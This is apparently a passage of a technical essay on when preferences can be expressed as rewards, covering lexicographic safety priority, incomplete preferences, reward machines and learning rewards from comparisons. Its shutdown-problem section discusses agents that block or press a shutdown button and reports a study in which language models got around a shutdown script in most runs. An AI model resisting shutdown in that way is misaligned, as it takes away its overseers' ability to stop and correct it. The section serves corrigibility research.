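Others give safety priority because some failures are permanent. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors minimize the chance of falling below a disaster threshold. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) argues that one doesn't have to assume such a preference, because the priority follows from failure being irreversible.

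An ordinary reward can produce something similar in an endless task. Suppose that any accident in plan A or B destroys the robot at the start, and that a surviving robot earns 1 at every step for ever, without a discount. If A also brings an expected bonus of 100, the expected totals after n steps are 100 + 0.99n for A and 0.991n for B. B is ahead from step 100,001 onwards, and a larger bonus only delays this. Under the "from some step onwards" test that Bowling and colleagues use, B is therefore better whatever the bonus. But survival doesn't have absolute priority over lasting gains. If a robot that survived plan A earned 1.01 per step instead of 1, A would stay ahead for ever.

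The main objection to absolute priority is that the second objective would almost never count, because two plans rarely have exactly the same risk. A parcel robot that puts safety first would give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion, and would stand idle in the depot if that were the only way to avoid all risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to goals that one can't trade off, and concede that these may be less common in practice.

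Estimating the risks makes the problem worse. Suppose two plans both have a true risk of 0.9%, and the designer simulates each 10,000 times. The two accident counts will match only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, chance decides which plan looks safer, and the reward does not affect the choice.

One remedy is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can produce circular preferences. Suppose the owner ignores differences below 0.1 percentage points, and three plans have risks of 0.90%, 0.98% and 1.06% and rewards of 0, 50 and 100. She prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, because the risks are close and the rewards are higher. But she prefers the first to the third, because the first is safer by more than 0.1 points. She could instead accept any plan within 0.1 points of the safest one available. That avoids the circle, but it again limits expected harm and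 so has the problems of other constrained objectives.

Absolute priority is most workable when the first objective is something the robot either does or doesn't do. Benavoli and colleagues argue that obeying a shutdown command is such an objective. Many plans obey it equally well, so ties are common, and the robot can choose among the tied plans by how well they accomplish its tasks. Shutting down can have bad consequences, but people can prepare for them, as airlines do by keeping a qualified pilot on board in case the autopilot is switched off. However, the ties disappear if the robot might fail to hear the command. A robot that gives absolute priority to the probability of obeying could then spend all its time checking its receiver.

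## Outcomes that cannot be ranked

An owner who gives safety absolute priority can still rank any two lotteries, as completeness requires. The economist Robert Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the vNM axioms, and in 1962 he published a utility theory without it.

### Indifference and having no preference

Suppose the parcel's owner can't choose between a dry parcel that arrives an hour late and a damp one that arrives on time. To find out whether she is indifferent or can't rank the two, philosophers slightly improve one option. If she is indifferent, she must prefer a dry parcel that arrives only fifty minutes late to the damp one, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent between the original two, and her preferences violate completeness.

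The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this test on coffee and tea. Someone may find that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse than a cup of tea, and may still not judge the tea better when it is made slightly more fragrant. Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which have no common unit of measurement, from incomparable ones. She thinks the coffee and the tea can be compared but are "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal. A utility can't represent parity either, because any number is larger than, smaller than or equal to any other.

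The test doesn't rule out that the owner has a complete ranking but doesn't know it yet. In that case, more experience with damp parcels might settle her answer. If she has no complete ranking, a designer who insists on an answer will still get one, but the resulting utility will partly reflect the interview rather than her preferences.

### A set of utilities

In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok worked out what replaces a single utility. Suppose there are finitely many trajectories, and preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity suited to incomplete preferences. Then there is a set U of utilities such that

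$$A \succeq B \iff u(A)\ge u(B)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U$$

So the owner prefers one lottery to another only if the first has at least as high an expected value under every utility in the set and a strictly higher one under at least one. If the first is higher under one utility and the second is higher under another, she has no preference between them. The following example uses two utilities, one that puts more weight on time and one that puts more weight on dryness.

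| Trajectory ends with | Time matters more | Dryness matters more |
|---|---|---|
| dry parcel, on time | 10 | 10 |
| damp parcel, on time | 8 | 4 |
| dry parcel, fifty minutes late | 5 | 9 |
| dry parcel, an hour late | 4 | 8 |
| lost parcel | 0 | 0 |

The owner prefers a dry parcel fifty minutes late to one an hour late, since it scores higher on both utilities. She has no preference between the damp parcel and either late one.

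An even chance of a dry parcel on time or a lost one is worth (5, 5). She has no preference between this gamble and the damp parcel, or between it and the dry parcel an hour late. But a coin toss between those two parcels is worth (6, 6), so she prefers the toss to the gamble. With a single utility, she could prefer the toss only if she preferred at least one of its outcomes to the gamble.

A designer could still use one number. Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, some single utility never contradicts the preferences a person has. The average of the two columns is such a utility here. A robot that maximizes it will never choose an outcome when the owner prefers another available one. However, the average ranks the dry parcel fifty minutes late (7) above the damp one (6), although the owner ranks neither above the other. If time gets 80% of the weight, the order reverses, with 5.8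 for the dry parcel and 7.2 for the damp one. A single reward is therefore enough for an owner who only wants to avoid worse outcomes, but not for one who wants the robot to leave such pairs unranked.

Each utility in the set can be the return of its own Markov reward. Adding the same transition to the start of two outcomes then multiplies the difference in each utility by that utility's discount. If the discounts are positive, this can't change whether the utilities rank the two outcomes the same way, so the owner's preferences satisfy memorylessness even if the discounts differ. Pitis's proof that a patient and an impatient objective have no consistent Markov combination doesn't apply, because it assumes completeness.

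However, such preferences may give little guidance. In the earlier example of work and play, each day the agent delays the job lowers the value for work and raises the value for play. An agent that requires both objectives to agree therefore has no preference among the plans, including never doing the job.

### Can a clerk exploit the owner?

The usual argument that rational preferences must be complete is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off than if they had refused them all. Suppose the owner has booked a dry delivery, fifty minutes late. A clerk offers to swap it for a damp delivery on time, and then offers to swap that for a dry delivery an hour late. If she accepts both offers, she has lost ten minutes and gained nothing. The argument has five premises:

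1. The owner has no preference between the damp delivery and either dry one, but prefers the earlier dry one to the later.
2. She knows from the start which offers the clerk will make.
3. If she has no preference between two options, she may choose either.
4. What she may choose depends only on the options still ahead of her, not on those she has given up.
5. Rational preferences never permit a series of choices that knowingly leads to something worse than what she could have kept.

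Her preferences allow her to accept each swap and end up worse off, so they aren't rational. The same argument applies whenever two outcomes remain unranked after one is slightly improved. But it shows only that she might accept both swaps, whereas someone with circular preferences wants each trade and may even pay for it.

*There are no coherence theorems* rejects the premise that only the options ahead matter. The owner can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the delivery that was fifty minutes late, she refuses the one that is an hour late and keeps the damp one. She avoids the loss without forming a preference between damp and dry.

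The reply works, but the owner now has to remember which options she turned down, because they determine whether she may swap the damp delivery for the dry one that comes an hour late. Her preferences themselves still satisfy memorylessness. People with complete preferences can safely forget the options they turned down, but that doesn't show that people with incomplete preferences must forget them too.

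In this case, the rule also makes the owner act as if she preferred the damp delivery to the later dry one. An agent that has turned down many options will therefore be less able to choose freely between options it doesn't rank. Some of this freedom may remain, because the owner can still swap the damp delivery for anything that isn't worse than what she gave up.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

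Thornley also proposes using incomplete preferences deliberately, to create an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out one of Thornley's theorems about why this is difficult. The agent can prevent the button press, leave the button alone or press it. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects without a shutdown to what it expects with one will reliably prevent the button press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

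An agent that was exactly indifferent would do neither, but a small improvement to one trajectory would end its indifference. For example, one extra delivery after the planned shutdown would give it a reason to resist. By contrast, an agent that lacks a preference between two trajectories can still lack one after such an improvement. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent should prefer one trajectory to another only if both have the same length, a condition he calls POST.

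We can express this condition with a set of utilities, each of which counts deliveries and adds a bonus or penalty for each length. The set includes every combination of bonuses and penalties. If two lotteries give different chances to some length, utilities with a large bonus for that length rank one lottery higher and utilities with a large penalty rank the other higher, so the agent has no preference. If the chances are the same for every length, the bonuses and penalties cancel, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected number of deliveries.

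This doesn't yet prevent resistance. Suppose the robot can give up one delivery to block the button. Blocking changes the odds of each length, so the robot has no preference and may do it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley adds conditions under which the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Suppose the robot can make two deliveries on a short day and five on a long one, but only one and four if it blocks the button. Blocking is worse for either length, so the robot leaves the button alone.

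Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot rank obedience above its tasks. Thornley's agent doesn't need to value obedience, but it must have no preference about how long it runs.

#### Training the agent

Thornley and his colleagues train agents with a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small maze several times, collecting coins, and can choose how long each round lasts. In simplified form, its reward for a round is the number of coins it collected divided by the most it could have collected in that length of time, multiplied by a factor such as 0.9 for every earlier round of the same length.

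Suppose there are two rounds and the agent always collects every coin it can. Its total is 1.9 if the rounds have the same length and 2 if they differ. If it can't remember the first round, it can't deliberately alternate. If it chooses the long round with probability p each time, the two lengths match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½. So its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, for an expected total of 1.95. The reward isn't Markov, because the reward for a round depends on earlier rounds.

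Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues used this reward in 2026 to train deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use neural networks, in grids of squares with coins, walls and a button that lengthens the round. As Thorstad describes, they measured two things:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l),\qquad \text{Usefulness}=\sum_l P(l)\,\frac{E[C\mid l]}{E^*[C\mid l]}$$

Here P(l) is the probability that a round has length l, C is the number of coins collected, and E* is the expected number of coins under the best policy for that length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

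Random choice alone doesn't show that an agent can't rank two outcomes, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. But DReST counts coins as a share of the maximum for each length, so adding coins to the longer round doesn't change the best odds of choosing it. This corresponds to the small-improvement test. The experiments show that training can produce this behaviour in small grids. Producing it in a capable agent that encounters unfamiliar ways to avoid a shutdown is much harder.

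#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In one grid, a round lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose a short round yields one coin and a long round yields two. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent averages 1.5. If the long round yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5, and the difference can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness measure doesn't capture this loss. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring how not paying affects his chance of going to jail.

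If only people can decide when a robot stops, they can let it run for as long as it is useful, and much of this disadvantage disappears. But the robot may also have to keep itself working. An agent that ignores the probabilities of different run lengths wouldn't skip a delivery to recharge its battery, because it would then deliver less in a run of any given length. The designer would have to arrange the charging some other way.

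Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows that such agents are needed. An agent can learn from a shutdown request that people expect something bad to happen, and if it cares about their wishes, it may then prefer to stop. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else is the same. Thorstad thinks an agent that cares about people would care about tampering after a request. He is probably right about such an agent, but a designer might want POST in case the agent doesn't care about people.

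The evidence from language models is mixed. Thorstad reports a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, and training away a preference for longer trajectories would address a different cause.

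### A best policy without a reward

An agent can also have a best policy when no reward represents the preferences used to judge it. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study tasks with finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps, without assuming that anything is Markov. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as any other policy after every history that can occur.

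Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that such a policy exists. In one counterexample, chance decides the agent's next observation. The owner wants the agent to take action a₁ as often as possible if a particular first step is certain, and as rarely as possible otherwise. No policy can make that step certain at the start, so the best plan avoids a₁. But once the step happens, it is certain, and the owner wants a₁ as often as possible. The owner with a safety limit had the same problem when she wanted the robot to rush before a coin toss but not after it.

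Consistency, a weaker form of independence, rules this out. It requires that if A is at least as good as B, then mixing the same C into both leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. Independence also requires the converse. So under consistency, mixing can turn a preference into indifference but can't reverse it.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that completeness, transitivity and consistency together guarantee that a deterministic optimal policy exists. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent has finitely many actions. Completeness and transitivity ensure that, after each past, one of these actions is at least as good as all the others. The agent fixes those choices and moves back one step. Each action there leads to a lottery over pasts, and the agent already knows the best continuation of each past. Consistency ensures that replacing any continuation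 with one at least as good never makes the lottery worse. The agent can therefore choose the best action again, and so on back to the start. This procedure generalizes the Bellman equations, the standard method for finding optimal policies from rewards.

One of their examples concerns unacceptable risk. The owner ranks accident-free lotteries by expected reward, puts every risky lottery below them, and ranks the risky ones only by their chance of an accident. Suppose she prefers one safe delivery to another. If she mixes the same chance of an accident into both, she becomes indifferent, because the risks are equal. This violates independence but not consistency. Her preferences also violate continuity, yet she still has an optimal policy. Lexicographic preferences violate only continuity, so the theorem covers them too.

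An optimal policy may still need more memory than the agent has. An agent that remembers only certain features of the past can act optimally if and only if, for every set of equally long histories it can't tell apart, the same action is best after every history in the set. For example, an owner who wants dry parcels in the office and damp ones in the bins can't get this from a robot that remembers only its current location, because it doesn't remember which parcels are damp.

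The theorem doesn't extend to incomplete preferences. If one action has utilities (4, 8) and another has (8, 4), neither is at least as good as the other, so there is no optimal policy. The owner can instead look for a policy such that she prefers no other policy to it. She can find one by maximizing a weighted average of her utilities, with positive weight on each.

But working backwards can now fail. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot gets an offer worth (3, −1) or one worth (−1, 3), and refusing either is worth (0, 0). She has no preference between accepting and refusing either offer, so the robot may refuse whichever it gets. But always refusing gives (0, 0), while always accepting gives an average of (1, 1), which she prefers. The robot therefore has to compare whole policies instead of making each choice separately.

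### Justice, breakfast and grasshoppers

Some critics think completeness excludes goals that matter. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis among three assumptions the field should reconsider, although they say it is not really a dogma. They argue that happiness and justice may be incomparable, and that a walk on the beach and breakfast may have no common measure of value. They recommend that researchers understand what they give up when they express a goal as a reward, and that they be open to other ways of stating goals.

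If somebody can say what chance of a walk would be exactly as good as breakfast, the vNM construction puts both on one scale, even without a common currency. Only incomparability conflicts with completeness. A defender of reward could answer the criticism about incomparability by showing that some single utility serves the designer's purpose without contradicting her preferences. That will often be possible, but not when the purpose is to leave two outcomes unranked, as with Thornley's agents. A set of rewards would then be a better notation. This fits Abel and Ho's view that a reward gets its meaning from the preferences it represents.

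Hamidi and Deacon base their argument on evolution. They describe the ultimate goal of living things as persisting long enough to reproduce, which organisms achieve partly by creating new niches. They argue that grass and grasshoppers survive in such different ways that there is no fact about which is better. Survival is also a threshold to meet rather than a quantity to maximize. They conclude that this goal gives no complete ordering of outcomes and that no single reward can represent it.

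That conclusion doesn't follow from a threshold. An agent that assigns utility 1 to surviving long enough to reproduce and 0 to failing can rank any two lotteries by their chance of success. It is indifferent between ways of surviving, but completeness allows indifference. The comparison between grass and grasshoppers also involves two organisms, while completeness is a condition on one agent's preferences.

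To make their case, Hamidi and Deacon would need a single organism that faces two ways of living and still doesn't prefer either after one improves slightly. They suggest that something like natural selection operates among patterns of activity within one brain, which might produce competing goals with no ranking between them, but they don't show that it does. If selection instead produced new goals over time, the animal's preferences might be complete at every moment and still change, which would be a problem for using one fixed reward throughout its life.

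## Adding memory, and other ways to state an objective

Some preferences in earlier sections had no Markov reward until the state recorded one more fact, such as whether the soil was already wet. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends on both the goal and what the state records.

### Visit A, then B

Suppose rooms A and B lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The robot starts in the corridor and can enter either room, and from either room it can only return to the corridor. Its owner gives a trajectory a utility of 1 if the robot enters B at some point after entering A, and 0 otherwise.

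If the state is just the robot's location, no Markov reward represents this goal. In the Markov Reward Theorem, the reward for a transition is the utility of that transition alone. No single transition completes the task, so every reward would be 0, and so would the utility of every trajectory.

An automaton with three states solves the problem. We call its states nodes, to keep them apart from the robot's locations.

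| Node | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A not visited) | go to node 1, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| 1 (A visited) | stay, reward 0 | go to node 2, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| 2 (task done) | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |

If the robot enters B, then A, then B again, it earns 0, 0 and 1. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced automata of this kind in 2018 and called them reward machines.

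If the state consists of both the location and the node, then entering B at node 0 and entering B at node 1 are different transitions, each with a fixed reward. The next node depends only on the current node and the robot's move, so the enlarged environment is still a Markov decision process. Krug and Neider (2026) use this construction in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* to prove that Q-learning over these location-node pairs finds an optimal policy under its usual conditions.

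The agent needs the node too. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that observes the node goes to A, back to the corridor and on to B, for a return of 0.81. If it observes only its location, any deterministic policy enters the same room every time and never finishes. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin whenever it is in the corridor, for an expected return of about 0.57. The difference between the two returns comes from how the agent represents its state, and Abel and colleagues left open what happens when a designer doesn't know this.

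### What the memory costs

The number of states becomes the number of locations times the number of nodes. Visiting ten rooms takes eleven nodes if the order is fixed, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if the robot can visit them in any order, because the machine has to record which rooms it has already visited.

The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues keeps a separate table of estimated returns for each node. One step of experience can update all the tables, because the machine determines what reward that step would have earned at every other node.

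Some goals cannot be expressed with any finite number of nodes. Suppose the robot should deliver exactly as many parcels to B as it collected from A, with no limit on how many it collects, and the machine has 100 nodes. There are 101 counts from 0 to 100, so two different counts must lead to the same node. From there the machine gives the same rewards for the same deliveries, although the owner wants a different number of deliveries in each case. Adding a counter fixes this, and Krug and Neider cite work on machines with counters and on machines with a stack. Limiting the number of parcels also fixes it, but the machine then needs one node per possible count.

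### Finding the machine

Someone also has to write the machine and a labelling function, which is a program that detects events such as "the robot is in A". Krug and Neider remove the labelling function by putting conditions on the raw state, such as "x is between 5 and 6 and y is between 5 and 6", into the machine itself. They call the result a symbolic reward machine.

Their program can also learn the machine while it learns to act. It starts with a single-node machine and predicts the reward for each step. When a prediction is wrong, it adds the trajectory to a list of counterexamples, and a logic solver looks for the smallest machine that fits the whole list. The user supplies the possible conditions in one version, while the solver finds the boundaries itself in the other.

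Krug and Neider tested this in an office building where the agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for reaching one office, then another, then its starting point. On a grid, both versions reached the best possible score. With continuous positions, they did well but fell short of the best. An ordinary deep-learning agent that saw the last 100 states did worse than agents with a machine, even though Krug and Neider expected 100 states to cover every step of the task. Summarizing the relevant facts in a node evidently helps more than including them somewhere in the input.

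One learned machine had one fewer node than the true machine. It gave a reward of 10 when the agent returned to the start, but it stayed in the same node, so it would have given another 10 if the agent had remained there. Episodes ended at that point, so no trajectory could reveal the difference. But someone who reused the machine in a task that continued would be rewarding the wrong behavior.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine from only the states and the agent's action probabilities, without seeing any rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different pasts, those pasts must have led to different nodes of the machine. A solver then looks for a machine and a labelling that separate every such pair of pasts.

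They also prove a limit on how long the pasts need to be. Suppose there are 16 locations and each machine has at most four nodes. Running the true machine and a candidate side by side gives at most 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations of location and nodes. A longer past must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop doesn't change where either machine ends up. So a candidate that separates every such pair of pasts of up to 256 steps also separates all the longer ones.

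In practice, much shorter pasts were enough. For a robot patrolling four rooms in order, all pasts of up to nine steps identified the machine, apart from the names of its nodes and labels. These pasts produced 414 million pairs, which took up about 25 gigabytes. Choosing the pairs that split the remaining candidates most evenly reduced this to about 292,000 pairs and halved the running time. The method still assumes a small, discrete world and exact knowledge of the agent's policy.

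Shehab and colleagues distinguish two reasons for an agent to need memory. It may be unable to see the whole state, as when the landing and the basement have the same grey wall, or its task may depend on what it has already done. Their method requires the agent to see the whole state. Otherwise, a change in its behaviour might reflect a guess about where it is, and the inferred machine would wrongly encode that guess as part of the goal.

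### Remembering the total

The state can include the return so far instead of a node. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study this addition, which they call stock augmentation, in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*.

Suppose a storeroom should contain three or four boxes at the end of the day, and a robot can bring one or three on its last trip. It should bring three if the room is empty, but only one if two boxes are already there. The robot's location is the same in both cases, so it also needs the number of boxes in the room to choose correctly. If the state includes that number, a reward of 1 for ending the day with three or four boxes, and 0 otherwise, is Markov.

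The same method works for the expected value of any function of the total, including the square root from the section on risk. If rewards are discounted, the agent may also need to know how much weight later rewards still have.

Adding the total also helps with some goals that violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the highest average over the worst half of outcomes. A policy that always earns 4 scores 4, and one that earns 2 or 10 with equal probability scores 2. The designer can get the first policy by setting a threshold of 4 and penalizing each unit the final total falls below it. The right threshold depends on what the environment allows, so she may have to try several.

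This finds the best policy but doesn't reproduce the full ranking. If each policy is mixed with an even chance of earning nothing, the worst half of outcomes in both mixtures is 0, so the designer is indifferent between them. No reward, with or without memory, can match both preferences.

In principle, a discounted return can record everything that happened. If transition "a" has a reward of 1, transition "b" has a reward of 2, and the discount is 0.1, then the trajectory "a, b, a" has a return of 1.21, whose digits give the transitions in order. Subramani and colleagues use this idea to prove that an arbitrary function of a discounted return can express any utility over trajectories. They point out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof doesn't give a practical method.

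### Several rewards with lower limits

Another option is to keep the same state and use several reward functions. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) accepts a policy if the expected return for each reward function reaches its own lower limit. The discount is fixed as part of the environment.

This can express the task of leaving exactly one of two lights on. With a discount of 0.9, let the first reward be 1 for each light left on, with a minimum return of 0.9, and the second be −1 for each light left on, with a minimum return of −1. Leaving one light on gives returns of either 1 and −1 or 0.9 and −0.9, and both pairs meet the minimums. Leaving both on gives 1.9 and −1.9, and the second return is too low. Leaving neither on gives 0 for both, and the first return is too low.

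Miura proves that enough rewards can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones if no acceptable policy has the same expected visit counts as an unacceptable one. This takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy, but there may be a very large number of unacceptable policies.

However, these limits also accept some random policies that they should exclude. Suppose the robot tosses a separate coin in each room. Its expected first return is 0.95 and its expected second return is −0.95, so it meets both limits, yet half the time it leaves both lights on or both off. Its visit counts are halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, and by Miura's theorem, no set of limits can exclude such a policy while accepting the other two.

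A reward machine can exclude the policy of tossing a separate coin in each room, because the machine checks each night separately. It would give that policy an average reward of 0.5. If the robot instead tossed one coin in the first room and did the opposite in the second, it would receive a reward of 1 every time, with the same visit counts. Subramani and colleagues point out more generally that reward machines can distinguish policies with identical visit counts once policies may depend on the past.

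### Which failures memory can fix

Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward can replace a rule for combining several expected returns. The reward must rank all policies as the rule does, with the same states and the same fixed discount. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. This result excludes lexicographic priorities, as well as nearly all cases of maximizing the smallest return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, or maximizing one return subject to a limit on another.

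For example, the owner of a robot that serves two offices might score each policy by the smaller of the offices' expected deliveries. A policy with expected deliveries of 4 and 0 scores 0, as does one with 0 and 4, but a coin toss between them gives an expected 2 and 2, which scores 2. Like the variance penalty, this preference violates independence, so no single reward can match it, even with memory.

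Skalse and Abate instead explain the result by saying that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. This explanation fits an owner who cares about the smaller total on each day. Memory solves her problem because her goal is a utility over trajectories. If the goal is instead the smaller *expected* return, a policy that randomizes the same way at every visit does as well as one with memory.

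Skalse and Abate also show that, in general, no Markov reward matches the expected value of a nonlinear function of the return. Adding the running total of reward to the state would remove this obstacle, but their definition doesn't allow it.

Some goals concern what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to the start. A longer record of the past doesn't help with these goals unless it contains evidence about the paths the agent didn't take.

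### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 kinds of objective in pairs. They place one kind above another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Policies may randomize but depend only on the current state. The designer chooses the reward and the discount, but the discount must be constant.

Five of the kinds turn out to be incomparable, since each can express a ranking that the other four cannot.

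| Kind of objective | How it scores a policy |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | expected discounted reward, where the reward can depend on the node |
| Average reward | long-run expected reward per step |
| Temporal logic | probability that the trajectory satisfies a formula, such as "B eventually follows A" |
| Function of the expected return | for example, 1 if the expected return is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise |
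| Regularized reward | expected return adjusted for how random the agent's choices are |

Some of the gaps are easy to find. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't strictly rank three policies that each produce a single trajectory with certainty. Average reward ignores anything that happens only at the beginning of a trajectory.

Arbitrary orderings of policies are the most expressive way to state an objective. Arbitrary utilities over trajectories are less expressive, and Subramani and colleagues ask whether there is much to gain from going beyond them. With finitely many trajectories, any ranking of lotteries that a utility can't express violates independence or continuity, so someone who accepts those axioms has no use for the extra expressive power.

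Subramani and colleagues conclude that no kind of objective is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. They prove their results about expressiveness, but the claim about ease of optimization is their judgement, as they didn't measure it. For example, one of the more expressive kinds needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, so a problem with 10 states and 4 actions needs 400 of them.

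The treatment of the discount also affects what these results mean.

| Work | What the objective must match | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Miura | acceptable and unacceptable policies | fixed with the environment |
| Skalse and Abate | ranking of all policies | fixed with the environment |
| Subramani and colleagues | ranking of all policies | free, but constant |
| Bowling and colleagues | preferences over lotteries | free for each transition, from 0 to 1 |

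If the environment fixes the discount at 0.9, an owner who discounts by 0.5 may have a task that no reward expresses. Subramani and colleagues would let her choose 0.5. But if an owner holds that one transition halves the value of everything after it, while another leaves it unchanged, there may be no constant discount that lets a reward express her task. Only Bowling and colleagues' version is sure to express it. A task that is inexpressible in one of these works may therefore be expressible in another.

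### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists distinguish syntax from semantics. The form is the notation, such as a reward function or a formula, and the meaning is the preference relation the notation expresses. The form determines how easily an agent can compute with the goal.

Two different reward functions can express the same objective. Abel and Ho give the example of reward shaping, where a designer adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Someone training for a marathon might reward themselves for running faster than the day before. Unless they also penalize getting slower, the best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the additions guaranteed not to change the best plan are differences between the potentials of two states, where a potential is a number assigned to each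 state.

Whether such an addition preserves the meaning depends on what the goal ranks. In an endless discounted task with a given start, it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But a finite trajectory that ends in a high-potential state keeps the bonus, so the ranking of finite trajectories can change.

Abel and Ho's table of goal languages has one column for what each language makes easy and another for what it can express. The main entry in the first column is dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns, can help an agent generalize. But if the agent still ranks policies by their average return, these methods can't express any more goals than an ordinary Markov reward can, as the table shows.

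The table lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, even though Bowling and colleagues' theorem about Markov rewards covers average reward. "Markov reward" has two senses here. In both, the reward depends only on the current transition, but in the table the term also appears to include the usual way of adding rewards up, with a constant discount below 1. Bowling and colleagues allow a discount of 1 and compare running totals.

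To see what the constant discount leaves out, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a room, and at each step it leaves for good with probability ε.

| Chance of leaving per step | Average reward | Return with γ = 0.9 | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | grows without limit |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 | 10 |

Under average reward, staying forever is best and every policy that might leave is equally bad. No discounted reward gives this ranking, because a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the return. If all policies with ε above 0 tied, the policy with ε = 0 would tie with them too. Bowling and colleagues' rule also ranks staying first, but it prefers a 1% chance of leaving to a 10% chance, whereas average reward ranks the two equally.

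Subramani and colleagues prove that average reward and discounted reward can each express rankings that the other can't. For example, a discounted reward can count an early bonus that leaves the long-run average unchanged. Calling average reward "more expressive" is therefore also too strong if that means it can express everything a discounted reward can.

The table also doesn't show how much computation a goal takes. It marks both average and discounted reward as supporting dynamic programming, although Abel and Ho note that averages are known to be harder to compute. It marks temporal logic the same way. A temporal logic formula for visiting ten rooms in any order needs only ten short clauses, but the reward machine for that formula needs 1,024 nodes.

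## Learning a reward from comparisons of trajectories

Few people could give the break-even odds that the vNM construction needs for every trajectory, so designers usually show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. They then train a policy to maximize that reward. Researchers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers of language models use it with pairs of written responses instead of clips.

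### The logistic choice model

A clip is a segment h of a trajectory, and R(h) is the sum of its rewards. In the standard model, a person who sees h and h′ chooses h with probability

$$P(h\text{ over }h')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(h)-R(h'))}}$$

If the sums are equal, the person chooses at random. If they differ by 1, the person chooses the clip with the higher sum 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The designer looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this approach in 2017.

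The vNM construction uses gambles to measure how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, whereas the model here estimates that strength from how often people contradict themselves. If the parcel robot's owner chose the stairs over the lift every time, the fitted difference between the two rewards would grow without limit, and only the order of the two would be meaningful. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that long clips can replace gambles. If rewards add up over steps, a clip that spends 70% of its steps in one state and 30% in another weighs the two states as a lottery with those odds would.

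The model assumes that preferences are additive, so a step counts for the same amount whatever came before it. It also assumes that all the answers reflect one stable ranking, even if they come from many people over several weeks. Finally, it assumes that errors are independent of each other and that the probability of an error depends only on the difference in summed reward.

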